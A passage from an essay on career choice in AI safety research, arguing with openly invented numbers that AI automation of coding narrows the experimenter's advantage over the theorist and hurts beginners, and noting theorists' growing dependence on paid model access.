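Empirical careers face the same pressure, since AI also writes most of the code at the leading companies. An experimenter can now leave most of a day's work, from writing test scenarios to fixing the scoring script, to an AI system. She still has to come up with a hypothesis worth testing and judge whether the results mean what they appear to mean. Olsson and Ngo both told newcomers to practise coding. Someone who follows that advice today will still learn a good deal, but will gain less of an advantage over other applicants than before.

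On the same invented figures as before, an experimenter's value started at 3 in 10,000 and a theorist's at 2 in 10,000. Experimenters already had a 60% chance of finishing in time, so AI can improve that chance by at most two-thirds, while the theorist's chance could triple. If AI also does four-fifths of the experimental work, the experimenter's value falls to 1 in 10,000, slightly below the theorist's 1.2. That difference is too small to base a decision on, but the calculation does show that automation is not a reason to prefer experiments. Automation may even reduce the value of experimental work more, because AI can improve experimenters' chance of finishing in time by less.

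More experiments may not remove the main doubt about experimental work, because even a thousand more tests of present models would provide little evidence about whether the findings hold for much more capable ones. Automation helps here if it lets researchers test each new model as soon as it exists. Experimenters still need computing power and access to models, however little time they spend on code.

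Theorists used to be able to work without expensive AI models or ties to AI companies. Fortnow asks whether universities will end up rewarding "access to the pricier AI models", and Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. An independent theorist on a small grant may find it harder to keep up with colleagues who have large AI budgets, and might become as dependent on AI companies as experimenters are.

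Beginners probably lose the most. If AI takes over much of what research contributors do, empirical work will have as few jobs for beginners as theory does, which removes one of theory's clearest disadvantages. But many people learned to become research leads in contributor jobs. Employers now have little reason to pay for the skill of rewriting known algorithms, which helped Ziegler get his job at OpenAI. Students can still do such exercises, or prove known theorems by hand, to gain the understanding that STOC and the hiring guidelines now try to test, but it is hard to find someone to pay for the years this takes.
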